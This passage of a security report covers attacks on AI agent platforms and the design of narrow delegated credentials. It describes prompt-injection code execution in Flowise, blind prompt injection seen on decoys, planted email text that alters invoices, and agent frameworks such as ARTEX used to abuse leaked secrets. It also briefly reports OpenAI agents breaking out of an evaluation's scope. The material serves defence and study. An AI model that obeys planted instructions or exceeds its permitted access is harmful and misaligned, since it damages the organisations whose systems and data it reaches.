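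Cura and a colleague had reported an earlier flaw in Flowise's CSV Agent in February 2026, and published descriptions disagree about its cause. Zero Day Initiative's *FlowiseAI Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) attributes the flaw to insufficient cleaning of the text that went into the prompt. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-41264* attributes it to the lack of a proper sandbox around the model's code. The second diagnosis is more useful, because no filter can reliably recognize every hostile request written in ordinary English. Flowise fixed the earlier flaw in version 3.1.0, but version 3.1.1 still ran the code without a sandbox, and Cura reported the new flaw on April 23.

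Version 3.1.3 removed the CSV Agent and a similar node for the database service Airtable, as well as the blocklist and Pyodide. Wiz's *CVE-2026-70477*, an AI-generated database entry, reports these removals and mentions no confirmed attacks. Removing a feature is a drastic fix, but anyone can verify it by checking that the node is gone.

Future flaws in Flowise will be harder to fix. On July 27, 2026, Flowise (2026) announced that it was winding down, and its team stopped supporting the software on August 31, nine days before the Zero Day Initiative published its advisory. Operators can maintain their own copies of the code or move to another product. Flowise's team explained that developers increasingly use coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenClaw for complex tasks. Those agents also run model-written code, and they usually have access to much more than a spreadsheet.

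### Earlier warnings about model-written code

Security researchers had described this kind of attack years before. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a report on risks for companies and public authorities, describes a hypothetical website that solves mathematical problems by having a model write code and then running it. A visitor could word a problem so that the resulting program encrypts a connected database.

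By then, researchers had found such flaws in real software. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) describes LLMSmith, the tool behind the count of 19 such flaws in 11 frameworks, which scans the source code of systems built on language models for ways to run code remotely. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) reports what appears to be an earlier count from the same project, with 13 flaws in six frameworks, 12 of which allowed code execution. Of 51 applications tested, 17 were vulnerable, 16 of them to code execution. Attackers could exploit these flaws through prompt injection, so the attacks resembled the main route in Flowise.

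These figures are useful as a historical record. A scanner finds only the kinds of mistake it was designed to detect, and developers have since rewritten or replaced much of the software.

### What researchers have studied

Academic research has concentrated on the text that goes into the model. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025, selected from 743 records screened in a search of six databases. It sorts attacks by the part of the agent affected, and a paper can count toward more than one part. Attacks on the model's inputs, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, appeared in 56 papers, or 66%. Attacks on its actions, such as misused tools and escapes from sandboxes, appeared in only four, or 4.7%.

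The 4.7% is probably too low, because the review's own classification cites nine different papers under actions, which would be about 11% of the total. Both figures are far below 66%. One reviewer did most of the sorting, although a second reviewer who checked 15 papers mostly agreed.

Hossain and colleagues attribute the imbalance mainly to convenience. A researcher needs only API access to attack a model's inputs, but needs a working agent with tools to study its actions. Later work also followed the pattern set by early chatbot research. The review measures what academics wrote about, not how often attacks occur. Many of the flaws in workflow builders and gateways became public through advisories and company reports, which a search for academic papers would mostly miss.

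### When the model misuses its authority

A model may also misuse its authority even when no attacker is involved. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to stay within a cybersecurity evaluation.

The two questions have the same answers here as for an open endpoint. Resistance to hostile instructions does not help when nobody has given any, but well-built software with narrow permissions can contain what the agent does. But the causes are quite different. An operator who finds that well-built software would have contained an incident still has to ask why the model acted as it did, because it may do the same again wherever the software has a gap.

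### A new class of threat or ordinary application security?

Most published flaws in this software are of kinds familiar to any application security team. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, examined 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related software. They found no new kind of coding mistake. The most common flaws were code injection, command injection and unsafe deserialization.

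Ma and colleagues collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI and machine-learning components, and five researchers reviewed each one. Only 41, or 1.4%, required a model's involvement to exploit. Another 75 were in features related to language models but could be exploited without a model's involvement. The percentage is low partly because the search was wide, and many of the components do much besides run language models. The reviewers left out cases with too little evidence, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

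On this view, a company should secure an agent as it would any other server, by patching it, requiring a login, isolating the code it runs and limiting its permissions. A practical advantage is that the company probably already has people who know how to do this. A separate AI security team might spend its time on prompt injection while nobody updates Langflow.

The opposing argument is that language models have a weakness developers can't completely remove. Developers can prevent SQL injection by keeping the user's values separate from the command, but they have no equally reliable way to separate data from instructions in a model's input. They can still block a harmful action that results.

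Flaws that involve a model also tend to be serious. Ma and colleagues found that 21 of the 41 were rated critical, a larger share than in any of their comparison groups. In 20 of the 41, the software ran code or expressions that the model had written, as Flowise did. The 20 combinations of AI repair agents and models that the researchers tried repaired the flaws in their collection less often than conventional flaws. Most of the failed repairs either left the vulnerability open or broke the feature. Human developers face the same dilemma, because software that lets a model write useful code may also let it write harmful code.

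Shifat and colleagues also give this side some support. They classified 100 of the advisories using a list of risks specific to language models, and 37 fitted more than one category. A single flaw might combine a manipulated prompt, an unchecked answer and a tool with too much power. GitHub's advisories have no field for the model's role, so the usual weakness label can hide it. For instance, GitLab's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026) lists the Flowise flaw only as code injection. The absence of new coding mistakes is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people who write advisories have to choose from an existing catalog of weaknesses.

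An agent may hold keys to a company's mail, files and databases, but this is a weaker reason to call the threat new, because build servers and integration services held similar collections before agents existed. The thieves who took Drift's tokens didn't need to manipulate its model. With an agent, however, someone who can't log in to anything may be able to use those credentials just by sending an email.

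The two sides disagree partly because they classify threats differently. If threats are classified by the mistake in the code, nearly all of them here are ordinary application security problems. Prompt injection is different when threats are classified by what a developer can do about them, because the developer has to build the rest of the system on the assumption that the model will sometimes obey an attacker. For most companies, it would make sense for the team that patches other software to patch agent software too. A separate review is worthwhile wherever a model's output reaches a tool that can do harm.

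### Where OWASP draws the line

The GenAI Security Project at OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of web application risks, maintains one list for applications built on language models and another for agents. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* explains that the first covers systems that generate content and the second covers systems that take action. The two questions divide risks by which defense would have worked rather than by what the system does.

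Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce the agent list by claiming that security "changed forever" once AI began taking actions. Steve Wilson, who founded the older list, says in *OWASP GenAI Security Project Releases Top 10 Risks and Mitigations* that agents reveal "a different class of threats".

Several of the ten categories closely match cases above. Agent goal hijack covers planted text that changes what an agent is trying to do. Unexpected code execution fits the Flowise flaw, and memory and context poisoning covers the false bank details. The rogue agents category covers agents that misbehave on their own. Identity and privilege abuse includes leaked credentials, and the supply-chain category covers compromised tools and plugins, so the list extends beyond failures of the model.

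The two lists overlap. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 edition of the older list ranks excessive agency third, after prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. Excessive agency means giving a model too much autonomy or permission, a risk that matters mainly when a system can act.

An open endpoint like Langflow's has no obvious place on the agent list. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes unexpected code execution as agents generating or running unsafe code without proper isolation or review, but no agent takes part when a stranger sends Python straight to the server. A company that checked its systems only against the agent list could easily miss such a flaw, so it also needs ordinary web application checks.

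## How often these systems are attacked and what attackers take

AI software accounts for a small share of the vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 vulnerabilities that his employer, VulnCheck, added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. Of these, 28, about 6%, were in AI systems. The largest categories were content management systems, which run websites (163), network edge devices such as firewalls (68), operating systems (44) and server software (40), according to Infosecurity Magazine.

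These are counts of vulnerabilities, so a flaw that one attacker tried once counts the same as one that criminals used against thousands of companies. The counts also depend on how closely software is monitored. Patchstack and Wordfence, which protect WordPress websites, were the first to report 90 of the 495. Attacks on less closely monitored software are more likely to go unreported.

The 28 also cover more than the application layer. The full report, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), lists Langflow, Flowise, n8n, LiteLLM and OpenClaw among the exploited products. It also lists MLflow, which developers use to build and track models.

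VulnCheck runs decoys, which are real vulnerable servers that it puts on the internet to record attacks. Attackers exploited 10 of the 28 AI software vulnerabilities (36%) on these decoys, compared with 11% of the other 467 vulnerabilities. Attackers may be scanning for AI software more than for other products, but VulnCheck can only see attacks on products it has chosen to run, so the difference may just reflect that it runs more AI software.

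### Two lists of exploited vulnerabilities

VulnCheck's list is longer than CISA's mainly because its criteria are less strict. VulnCheck's *Coverage Criteria* allows any vulnerability that somebody has publicly reported as exploited or that the company's decoys have detected, even if it has no patch or CVE number. CISA's list requires a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, such as an update, according to *CISA KEV*, an independent guide from Risk Based Prioritization. CISA's *BOD 22-01* explains that the list was created to tell federal agencies what they must fix, so it makes sense to leave out flaws that nobody can yet fix.

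In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 vulnerabilities. CISA had listed only 12 of them when Garrity wrote. The 49 it had not listed included two Langflow flaws, CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-5027, which intruders had used to collect credentials and install cryptocurrency miners.

Neither list covers attacks that need no vulnerability. The thieves who took Salesforce data through Drift used valid tokens. An attacker who logs in to LiteLLM with the default master key is also using the product as designed. Prompt injection often has no CVE either, unless someone traces the harm to a specific software flaw.

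Microsoft measured attacks using records from AI systems on its Azure cloud. Malicious links made up 52% of the attack activity it observed, jailbreaks 16%, abuse of tools and agents 12%, and abuse of identities and credentials 10%. Most of this activity targeted the model's inputs or outputs. But a cloud provider that monitors AI workloads is well placed to see hostile prompts, and may see much less of what happens on a Langflow server that a customer runs on its own.

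### How soon attacks begin

The median time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. VulnCheck's breakdown shows how much that median hides:

| Time from publication to first evidence of exploitation | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15% |
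| 32 to 365 days | 156 | 32% |
| 1 to 2 years | 56 | 11% |
| More than 2 years | 92 | 19% |

The median time from publication to exploitation is 80 days, but operators can't count on having that long to patch. Attackers had begun exploiting almost a quarter of these vulnerabilities by the day they were published. They also keep finding uses for old flaws, which raises the median.

Newer figures from the security firm Rapid7, for the third quarter of 2026, show much shorter times from disclosure to exploitation. 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026), and severe flaws were exploited in three days on average (Townsend, 2026). In VulnCheck's data, the share exploited within a month was only 39%. The two firms are probably counting different sets of vulnerabilities, since including even a few very old flaws would raise Rapid7's average far above three days.

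Attackers may also have sped up. Garrity found no surge in early attacks through June, with about 200 vulnerabilities exploited within 31 days of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025. But by September 30, Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation.

None of these figures is specific to AI software. For AI software there are only individual cases, such as Langflow, where attacks began within 20 hours, and LiteLLM, where they began within 36 hours. Security firms tend to publicize the fast cases, so these show how quickly attacks can begin but may not be typical.

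### Exposed servers

Techzine reports that attackers found AI servers through Shodan and Censys, search engines that researchers also use to count exposed servers. According to the report, attackers began trying to exploit a server within hours of its appearance in the search results.

The published counts, such as Censys's 12,520 open MCP services in April 2026 and Wiz's 3,074 LiteLLM gateways, cover only parts of the application layer. They also can't be used to count victims, because some of the servers hold nothing of value and others are decoys.

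### Wiz's decoys

For 90 days, Wiz ran decoys that imitated LiteLLM, Flowise, LangChain, Langflow, the database ChromaDB, the model server Ollama and other AI services. Wiz does not report the total number of attacks, but it describes three patterns in detail.

In the first pattern, attackers exploited LiteLLM's MCP features. Some sent one-character tokens to get past the faulty login check. Others used the connection test to run a program that downloaded a cryptocurrency miner. The program then answered the gateway as a real tool server would, so the test appeared to succeed. It deleted the downloaded files while the miner kept running in memory. The program also sent its output to the attacker in the description of a fake tool.

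Wiz calls the second pattern blind prompt injection. An attacker who can't see an agent's output asks it to run a command that looks up an address on the attacker's domain. If the lookup arrives, the attacker knows that the agent has a shell and will run commands it is sent. Wiz saw such lookups from decoys imitating LangChain, Flowise, Open WebUI and Node-RED. Later commands fetched further instructions from a public text-sharing site, and successful sessions ended with the attacker installing a cryptocurrency miner.

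Wiz captured the commands in this case but not the prompts, so the evidence that a prompt made a model run the commands is indirect. Wiz says it reconstructed the prompt in its report from published techniques and the programs that ran. Attackers also use this kind of lookup to confirm ordinary code execution flaws, which Flowise has had, and Node-RED, an automation tool, can run commands without a model.

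Once inside, attackers took LiteLLM's master key from memory. They also tried the default key and, where it worked, asked the model behind the gateway for its name. Wiz thinks this helped them decide whether to steal the provider key, use the model themselves or move on. On a Langflow decoy, an attacker hid a cryptocurrency miner in a folder with the same name as Claude Code's settings folder, where an administrator might not think to look.

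### Zenity's and Pillar's decoys

Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on decoy model servers, gateways and agents in several clouds and regions. More than a third came from the two campaigns against LiteLLM's connection test and guardrail tester. The first used more than 20 internet addresses and the second used eight, so both may be the work of a few people with automated tools.

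Zenity saw one attacker use a decoy's model to run Strix, an AI agent for finding security weaknesses, against a French online shop. The agent's instructions were to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission, though repeated retry commands suggest that a person was supervising it. In another case, a person using OpenAI's Codex accidentally sent their session through a decoy and revealed a scanner they were building to find public LiteLLM gateways.

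The security firm Pillar recorded 35,000 attack sessions on its decoys between December 2025 and January 2026. Techzine reports 972 sessions a day, which implies that the count covers about 36 days. By the end of January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign that was mapping MCP servers, probably to find ways into the networks behind them.

Pillar's 35,000 sessions and Zenity's 10,000 attempts can't be compared directly because the firms counted different things on different numbers of decoys. A company also can't use either total to estimate its own chance of an attack, because one scanner that visits every address on the internet will show up on every decoy, while an attacker who studies one particular company will probably never touch any of them.

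Decoys are also poor at detecting attacks that depend on the system doing real work. An invoice agent with a real mailbox receives messages from hundreds of outsiders, any of whom could plant instructions, but a decoy gets little mail. Quiet thefts from real companies don't appear in these studies. The firms that run the decoys also sell protection against the attacks they find, so they have reason to choose alarming examples, even if each example is accurate.

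### How attackers make money

Cryptocurrency mining is attackers' best-documented source of income, because the miner has to run on the victim's machine, where a decoy server can record it. VulnCheck, Wiz and Microsoft all found miners or preparations for mining on AI servers, but none reports how much the attackers earned. For mining, the only advantage of a server that runs AI software is that it is often easy to break into.

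Attackers can also resell access to models, a practice called LLMjacking. Pillar traced the main campaign it studied to three connected operations. One scanned for open AI servers, another tested whether they worked, and a marketplace called silver.inc sold access to more than 30 model providers. Techzine reports discounts of 40% to 60%, so a buyer would pay $40 to $60 for calls that cost the owner of a stolen key $100. If the model runs on the victim's own server, the victim loses computing power instead. The marketplace and its prices are well documented, but there is little documentation of how much it sold.

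Some intruders keep the access for themselves. Zenity found a group that had used up its paid credits and was running a system of five agents through a decoy server. Zenity learned from error logs that the group had configured the system to use the decoy as a backup for its usual providers. The owner of a real server could face a large bill and questions about what the agents had done.

The theft of cloud credentials and provider keys is also well documented, but what attackers do with them is usually unknown. Garrity writes only that the credentials taken from Langflow decoys were "likely" for services such as OpenAI and Claude. A decoy can't show much more than this, because its credentials don't lead to a real company's data. The Drift thefts are better evidence of what attackers gain from such credentials, because investigators could follow the stolen tokens into customers' systems.

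The evidence for ransomware is the weakest. Wiz repeats other researchers' finding that the Qilin group exploited LiteLLM, but names no victim or payment. A reported link to one group doesn't show how often ransomware gangs use a gateway's cloud credentials, though they would have good reason to want them.

### From a public repository to a key vault

Attackers now also use AI agents to find and use stolen credentials. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 5, 2026) describes attackers who searched GitHub for OAuth application secrets using ARTEX, an open-source framework for security testing with AI agents.

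Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), an article sponsored by GitGuardian, retells the fastest case. An agent searched public repositories, found an application's secret and used it to sign in as that application to Entra ID, Microsoft's login service. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was taking data from Azure Key Vault, where companies store passwords and keys. Some of its requests had failed because they used the wrong version of the vault's interface, but the agent corrected them in about 28 seconds without human help.

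The article argues that the time between a leak and its first abuse has shrunk. This case doesn't measure that time, because the five minutes start with the search and the secret may have been public for years. *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub* (Arghire, 2026) reports that roughly 200,000 of those credentials appeared after GitHub began blocking recognizable secrets by default, so most are older than that change. The case does show that the owner may have almost no time to react after an agent finds a working secret.

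*Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that the campaign affected several organizations. On October 28, attackers at a single internet address began signing in to their systems with stolen application credentials. In one case, the attackers took data from key vaults and storage accounts and used the victim's Azure AI services. Nothing in these accounts indicates that the leaked secrets came from AI software, but agents and workflow builders hold the same kind of credential.

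Official reports confirm that ARTEX is in wide use. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that attackers have abused it since at least August and describes intrusions in which they gained privileged access in under three hours. The alert originally stated that attackers had gained access to more than 2,250 customers' systems by compromising ConnectWise's cloud backup service. The version in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days later, mentions only attempted sign-ins. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX, the agentic AI framework* (2026) reports that the users include Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet, its names for a Chinese and a North Korean state group.

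ARTEX's developer removed it from GitHub on October 8, but copies had already spread. The FBI cites researchers who found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet in early November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports 8,427 panels from web crawls between June 1 and November 24, with 7,596 first seen after the removal. The larger count covers almost six months and includes panels that have since gone offline, so it doesn't show that use grew fivefold in a few weeks. Some of the panels belong to researchers and authorized testers.

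It is still unclear how many attacks involve such tools. Townsend reports that AI appeared in 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter, before the October campaigns. On December 5, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described ARTEX as one example of a broader shift to largely automated attacks, but gave no number of incidents.

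## Narrower credentials and separate agent identities

The application secret in the fastest ARTEX case worked for anyone who had a copy, and would have kept working until its owner replaced it. Many agents use similar credentials because a static key is often the quickest way to get an agent running. An agent can also use its user's login session, get a token issued on the user's behalf, or have its own identity.

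### Four ways to give an agent authority

| Source of authority | What the log shows | What revocation costs | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared static key | That someone used the key | Replacing the key in every program that uses it | Everything the key allows, until someone replaces it |
| The user's own session | The user | Logging the user out too | Most of what the user can do, until the session ends |
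| Token issued on the user's behalf | The user and the agent, if the token names both | Withdrawing one agent's permission to act for one user | The actions the token covers, usually for an hour or less |
| The agent's own identity | The agent, but not who asked | Disabling the agent for everyone who uses it | Everything the agent may do for any user, until its credential expires |

A static key doesn't prove who is calling, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If six agents and a reporting script share a key, replacing it interrupts all seven until somebody gives them the new key. Owners therefore have a reason to put off replacing a shared key, even one that has leaked.

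When an agent uses a person's session, its actions are recorded as that person's. If the invoice agent changed a supplier's bank account while working in the finance manager's session, the accounting log would show that she had done it, and she might be unable to prove otherwise. Consumer websites have the same problem when customers give their passwords to agents. NIST reports that the standards body FIDO is looking at ways to give agents credentials tied to their users, but this work is at an early stage.

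An agent that runs overnight with no user present needs its own identity. However, when many people share such an agent, they may all gain its access, much as they do with a maker's credentials. A company can use the agent's identity to prove which program is calling, together with a token that identifies the person it is acting for.

Short lifetimes reduce the need for revocation, because a stolen credential soon stops working even if nobody notices the theft. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends them as an alternative to explicit revocation and calls static API keys "an antipattern". As with cloud roles, a short lifetime doesn't stop an intruder who is still on the server, and it may still be too long against an automated attacker such as the ARTEX agent.

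An OAuth extension called DPoP makes a stolen token harder to use by tying it to a private key, which the program must use to sign each request. A thief who finds the token in a log can't use it without the key. An intruder on the server might copy both, unless the key is in hardware that never releases it.

### Intersection instead of union

When a runtime stores several credentials together, an intruder's reach is the union of what they allow. Delegated permission should instead be an intersection. If U is the set of things the user may do, G is what the agent may do and T is what the task requires, the agent should get only

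P = U ∩ G ∩ T

The finance manager may approve payments, but she can't delegate that power to the invoice agent if the company doesn't let the agent approve them. An intern who may not enter invoices can't do so through the agent either. Even if the manager and the agent may both read supplier contracts, the agent can't read them for a task that doesn't need them. Because the agent's access must meet all of these conditions, adding another can never expand it, as adding a credential could.

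A strict intersection would break some useful agents. If the employee who asked for the Halden Paper invoice has no access to the accounting database, the agent could not enter the invoice for her. The company could give her a narrow right to add invoices through an accounting service, without a database login. Or it could let the agent use its own identity for that step, with a separate rule about who may ask. The first option is easier to check, because the accounting service enforces the rule about her access however she reaches it.

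A company directory can hold the user's and the agent's permissions, but somebody has to work out which permissions each task requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for permissions based on job roles because nobody could reset an employee's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can calculate the permissions when it assigns the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that the text can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may contain requests that go beyond what the user intended. This is another reason to lock the permissions before the agent opens any email.

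### Token exchange for one invoice

OAuth token exchange lets a program trade one token for another that is narrower or meant for a different service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a program requests the new token from an authorization server, the service that issues tokens. Suppose the company's accounting database accepts only a password, so the company puts it behind a service that accepts such tokens. The lifetimes below are examples.

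1. The employee logs in and allows the invoice agent to act for her. The authorization server signs a token that names her and gives it to the runtime. It lasts an hour, and the accounting service does not accept it.

2. The platform that hosts the agent gives the runtime a second short-lived token, which proves that the runtime is the invoice agent.

3. The employee asks for the March invoice. The runtime sends both tokens to the authorization server and requests a new one, with permission to read Halden Paper's supplier record and add one invoice.

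4. The authorization server verifies both tokens and applies the company's rules about the employee, the agent and the task. It can grant less than the runtime requested. It then signs a token that names the employee as the user, the agent as the party acting for her, and the accounting service as the audience. The token expires in ten minutes.

5. The runtime sends this token to the accounting service, which checks the signature, audience, expiry time and permissions. It adds the invoice and records both names. The mail server would reject the same token because it names another audience.

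6. For the next invoice, the runtime has to ask again. The authorization server refuses if an administrator has disabled the agent or the employee's account.

The standard defines the exchange but leaves the rules in step 4 to the company, so an authorization server with loose rules could issue a token for everything the employee can do. The limit of one invoice also works only if the accounting service keeps count. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the employee. A company that wants to distinguish her actions from the agent's has to use the form that names both.

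Ordinary OAuth permissions are often broad labels, such as "read mail". An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program request narrower access, such as to one supplier's record, if the service can enforce that limit.

### The agent's reach, recalculated

Suppose the company also issues tokens this way for the mailbox, the drive and the chat. The figures in every column are invented, and those in the first are from the earlier calculation.

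| Items that can be read | With stored credentials | By the employee | By the agent under its own rules | By both | By both, and needed for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 40,000 | 25,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 6 |
| Drive files | 12,000 | 5,000 | 800 | 600 | 0 |
| Accounting records | 150,000 | 9,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 |
| Chat messages and attached files | 23,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 400 | 1 |
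| Total, counting each item once | 223,000 | 45,000 | 16,800 | 11,000 | 8 |

The six emails are everything Halden Paper sent in March. Only one contains the invoice, but the agent has to search them to find it.

An intruder who copies the tokens during this task can read 8 items instead of 223,000. They can add one invoice and post one reply, whereas the stored credentials would have let them alter 150,000 records and post in 40 channels. They can still make up to $2,000 of model calls a month with the model-provider key, because the agent needs the model for every task.

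The last column offers no protection if the runtime tells the authorization server what the task is, because an intruder who controls the runtime can invent tasks. The intruder could then read all 11,000 items in the "by both" column while the employee's one-hour token lasts, and more if other employees are using the agent. It would be safer for the chat service to send the employee's request directly to the authorization server.

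One service with coarse permissions can also undo most of the reduction. If the mail service can only issue a token for all the mail the employee can read, the total rises from 8 to 25,002.

An intruder who stays on the server also gets the tokens for each new invoice. At 4,000 invoices a year and 8 items each, that is about 2,700 items in a month, still far below 223,000. The company also has that month to notice the intrusion, whereas stored credentials expose everything on the first day.

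### Credential brokers

Some services accept only a password or a static key. A credential broker lets an agent use such a service without giving the secret to the runtime. The runtime sends its request to the broker, which identifies the agent, checks that the destination and operation are on an approved list, adds the secret and forwards the request. The broker then returns the response to the runtime. The proxy in Anthropic's Managed Agents works this way for tool tokens, and a model gateway does the same for provider keys.

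Kasselman and colleagues require only that the model have no access to credentials. A runtime can meet this requirement by keeping secrets out of the model's input, but an intruder who runs commands on the server could still read them. A broker on a separate machine protects against that intruder too. In a response to NIST, the company Project Navi proposes a similar separation for software-development agents, with an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged runner in separate containers.

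The broker has to tie each secret to a fixed destination. Otherwise, an intruder could name their own server and receive the secret, as attackers tried to do with LiteLLM's connection test. The broker should also remove the secret from responses, since some services repeat parts of a request in their error messages. The runtime also needs a way to prove its identity to the broker. If it uses a static key, a thief can copy it and send requests from any machine that can reach the broker.

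A broker also collects secrets in one place, so it carries the same risk as a gateway. But it can be a much simpler program, with no administration page on the internet and no feature for running users' code.

### Misuse of a permitted request

A hijacked agent can still misuse a request it is allowed to make. Suppose an attacker takes over Halden Paper's email account and plants text in an email containing a genuine invoice for $4,800, and the text makes the model enter $48,000. The token permits one new invoice from Halden Paper, and the destination and operation are on the broker's list, so the accounting service adds the entry. It correctly records which employee and agent were responsible.

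The narrower token would stop the earlier attack on this agent, which used planted text to try to replace a different supplier's bank account. To stop the false amount, the company would have to restrict the contents of the request as well as the operation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends applying least privilege, which means granting only the access a job needs, to a tool's arguments as well as to the choice of tool. It also recommends limiting how much data the tool returns and how much authority one agent can pass to another.

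For example, the accounting service could reject any invoice that doesn't match a purchase order. This works for paper the company ordered in advance. If there is no order, the amount may appear only in the email, and someone has to check it another way.

### How far permissions can shrink

A company that cuts an agent's permissions too far will stop it from doing its job. *PRISM* (2026) describes a way to find out by experiment how far they can be cut. The researchers take tools away from an agent and observe whether it can still complete the task. They can reset the test environment and try again, which isn't practical with human employees. Designers of job roles have instead relied on records of past use, which show that someone used a permission but not whether they needed it. The researchers also train a program to assign a role from the task description before the agent starts. The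 evaluation covers 325 tasks and 160 tools.

Agents use more powerful tools than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 544 scenarios in which a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the 11 agents tested chose an overprivileged tool in more than 30% of cases. An administrator who based permissions on those agents' logs would give them more access than they need.

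Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, defined in advance what authority was sufficient for each task, then trained a small model on 1,500 tasks to stay within it. On 500 new tasks, the rate of "safe success" rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, and events in which the model used excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. The results come from a selected training run, so a typical run may do worse. They suggest that an agent can use less authority and still finish its work. But the training changes the model's behavior, so it doesn't limit an intruder who has the agent's credentials.

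A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, more than one minimal set was sufficient, and none contained another. For Google the figure was 3.2%. The alternative sets always authorized different operations, so someone has to decide which would do less harm if misused. Microsoft's scale of permission levels is a poor guide, because it gives the same level to a grant that reaches 355 endpoints and one that reaches 11.

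*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* concludes that setting permissions for each task is feasible. It argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however capable it becomes. That is true only if the agent can't reach another copy. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may find abandoned credentials or exploit a vulnerability to get more access.

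None of this work gives a general figure for how much access an agent can lose before its tasks fail. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate these systems, and recommends measuring wrongful refusals, the burden on users and delays, along with the share of attacks prevented.

Even a low rate of wrongful refusals can interrupt work often. If processing an invoice takes five tool calls and the authorization system wrongly refuses 2% of calls, independently, the chance of at least one refusal per invoice is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. At 4,000 invoices a year, about 384 would be interrupted, more than seven a week. Staff would probably soon ask for broader permissions.

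### Standards and products in late 2026

Several of the necessary parts are already in use. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has approved one for token exchange. SPIFFE, a system that gives programs short-lived identities, is "widely deployed and operationally mature", according to Kasselman and colleagues. Agents can use both, but most of the rules for doing so are still drafts.

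Kasselman and colleagues propose combining these existing standards and giving each agent exactly one identifier. WIMSE, an IETF working group on identities for programs, has adopted the proposal and replaced it with its own draft. Adoption means the group is working on the text and does not imply IETF approval.

Other drafts address agents that pass work to one another. If the invoice agent asks a second agent to contact the accounting service, the service needs to know about both agents and the employee. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing standards have no consistent way to represent these relationships across token types. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds that a token can list earlier agents, but no common rules exist for preserving and checking the list through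 several exchanges. It proposes six versions of such rules, which differ in how much of the list they disclose.

The proposals are hard to follow even for specialists. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independent proposals that are both called AAuth. One would extend OAuth, and the other is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. The foundation's AuthZEN specification lets a program check with a separate service whether to permit an action. In a reply to NIST, an OpenID Foundation (2026) community group warned that agents need fine-grained results from identity systems that are still maturing.

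NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it published a draft concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, offers a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and still invites more. The center plans a demonstration project but has yet to draft its description. NIST has finished more general guidance on protecting access tokens, released on September 15 (NIST, 2026). The guidance covers how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

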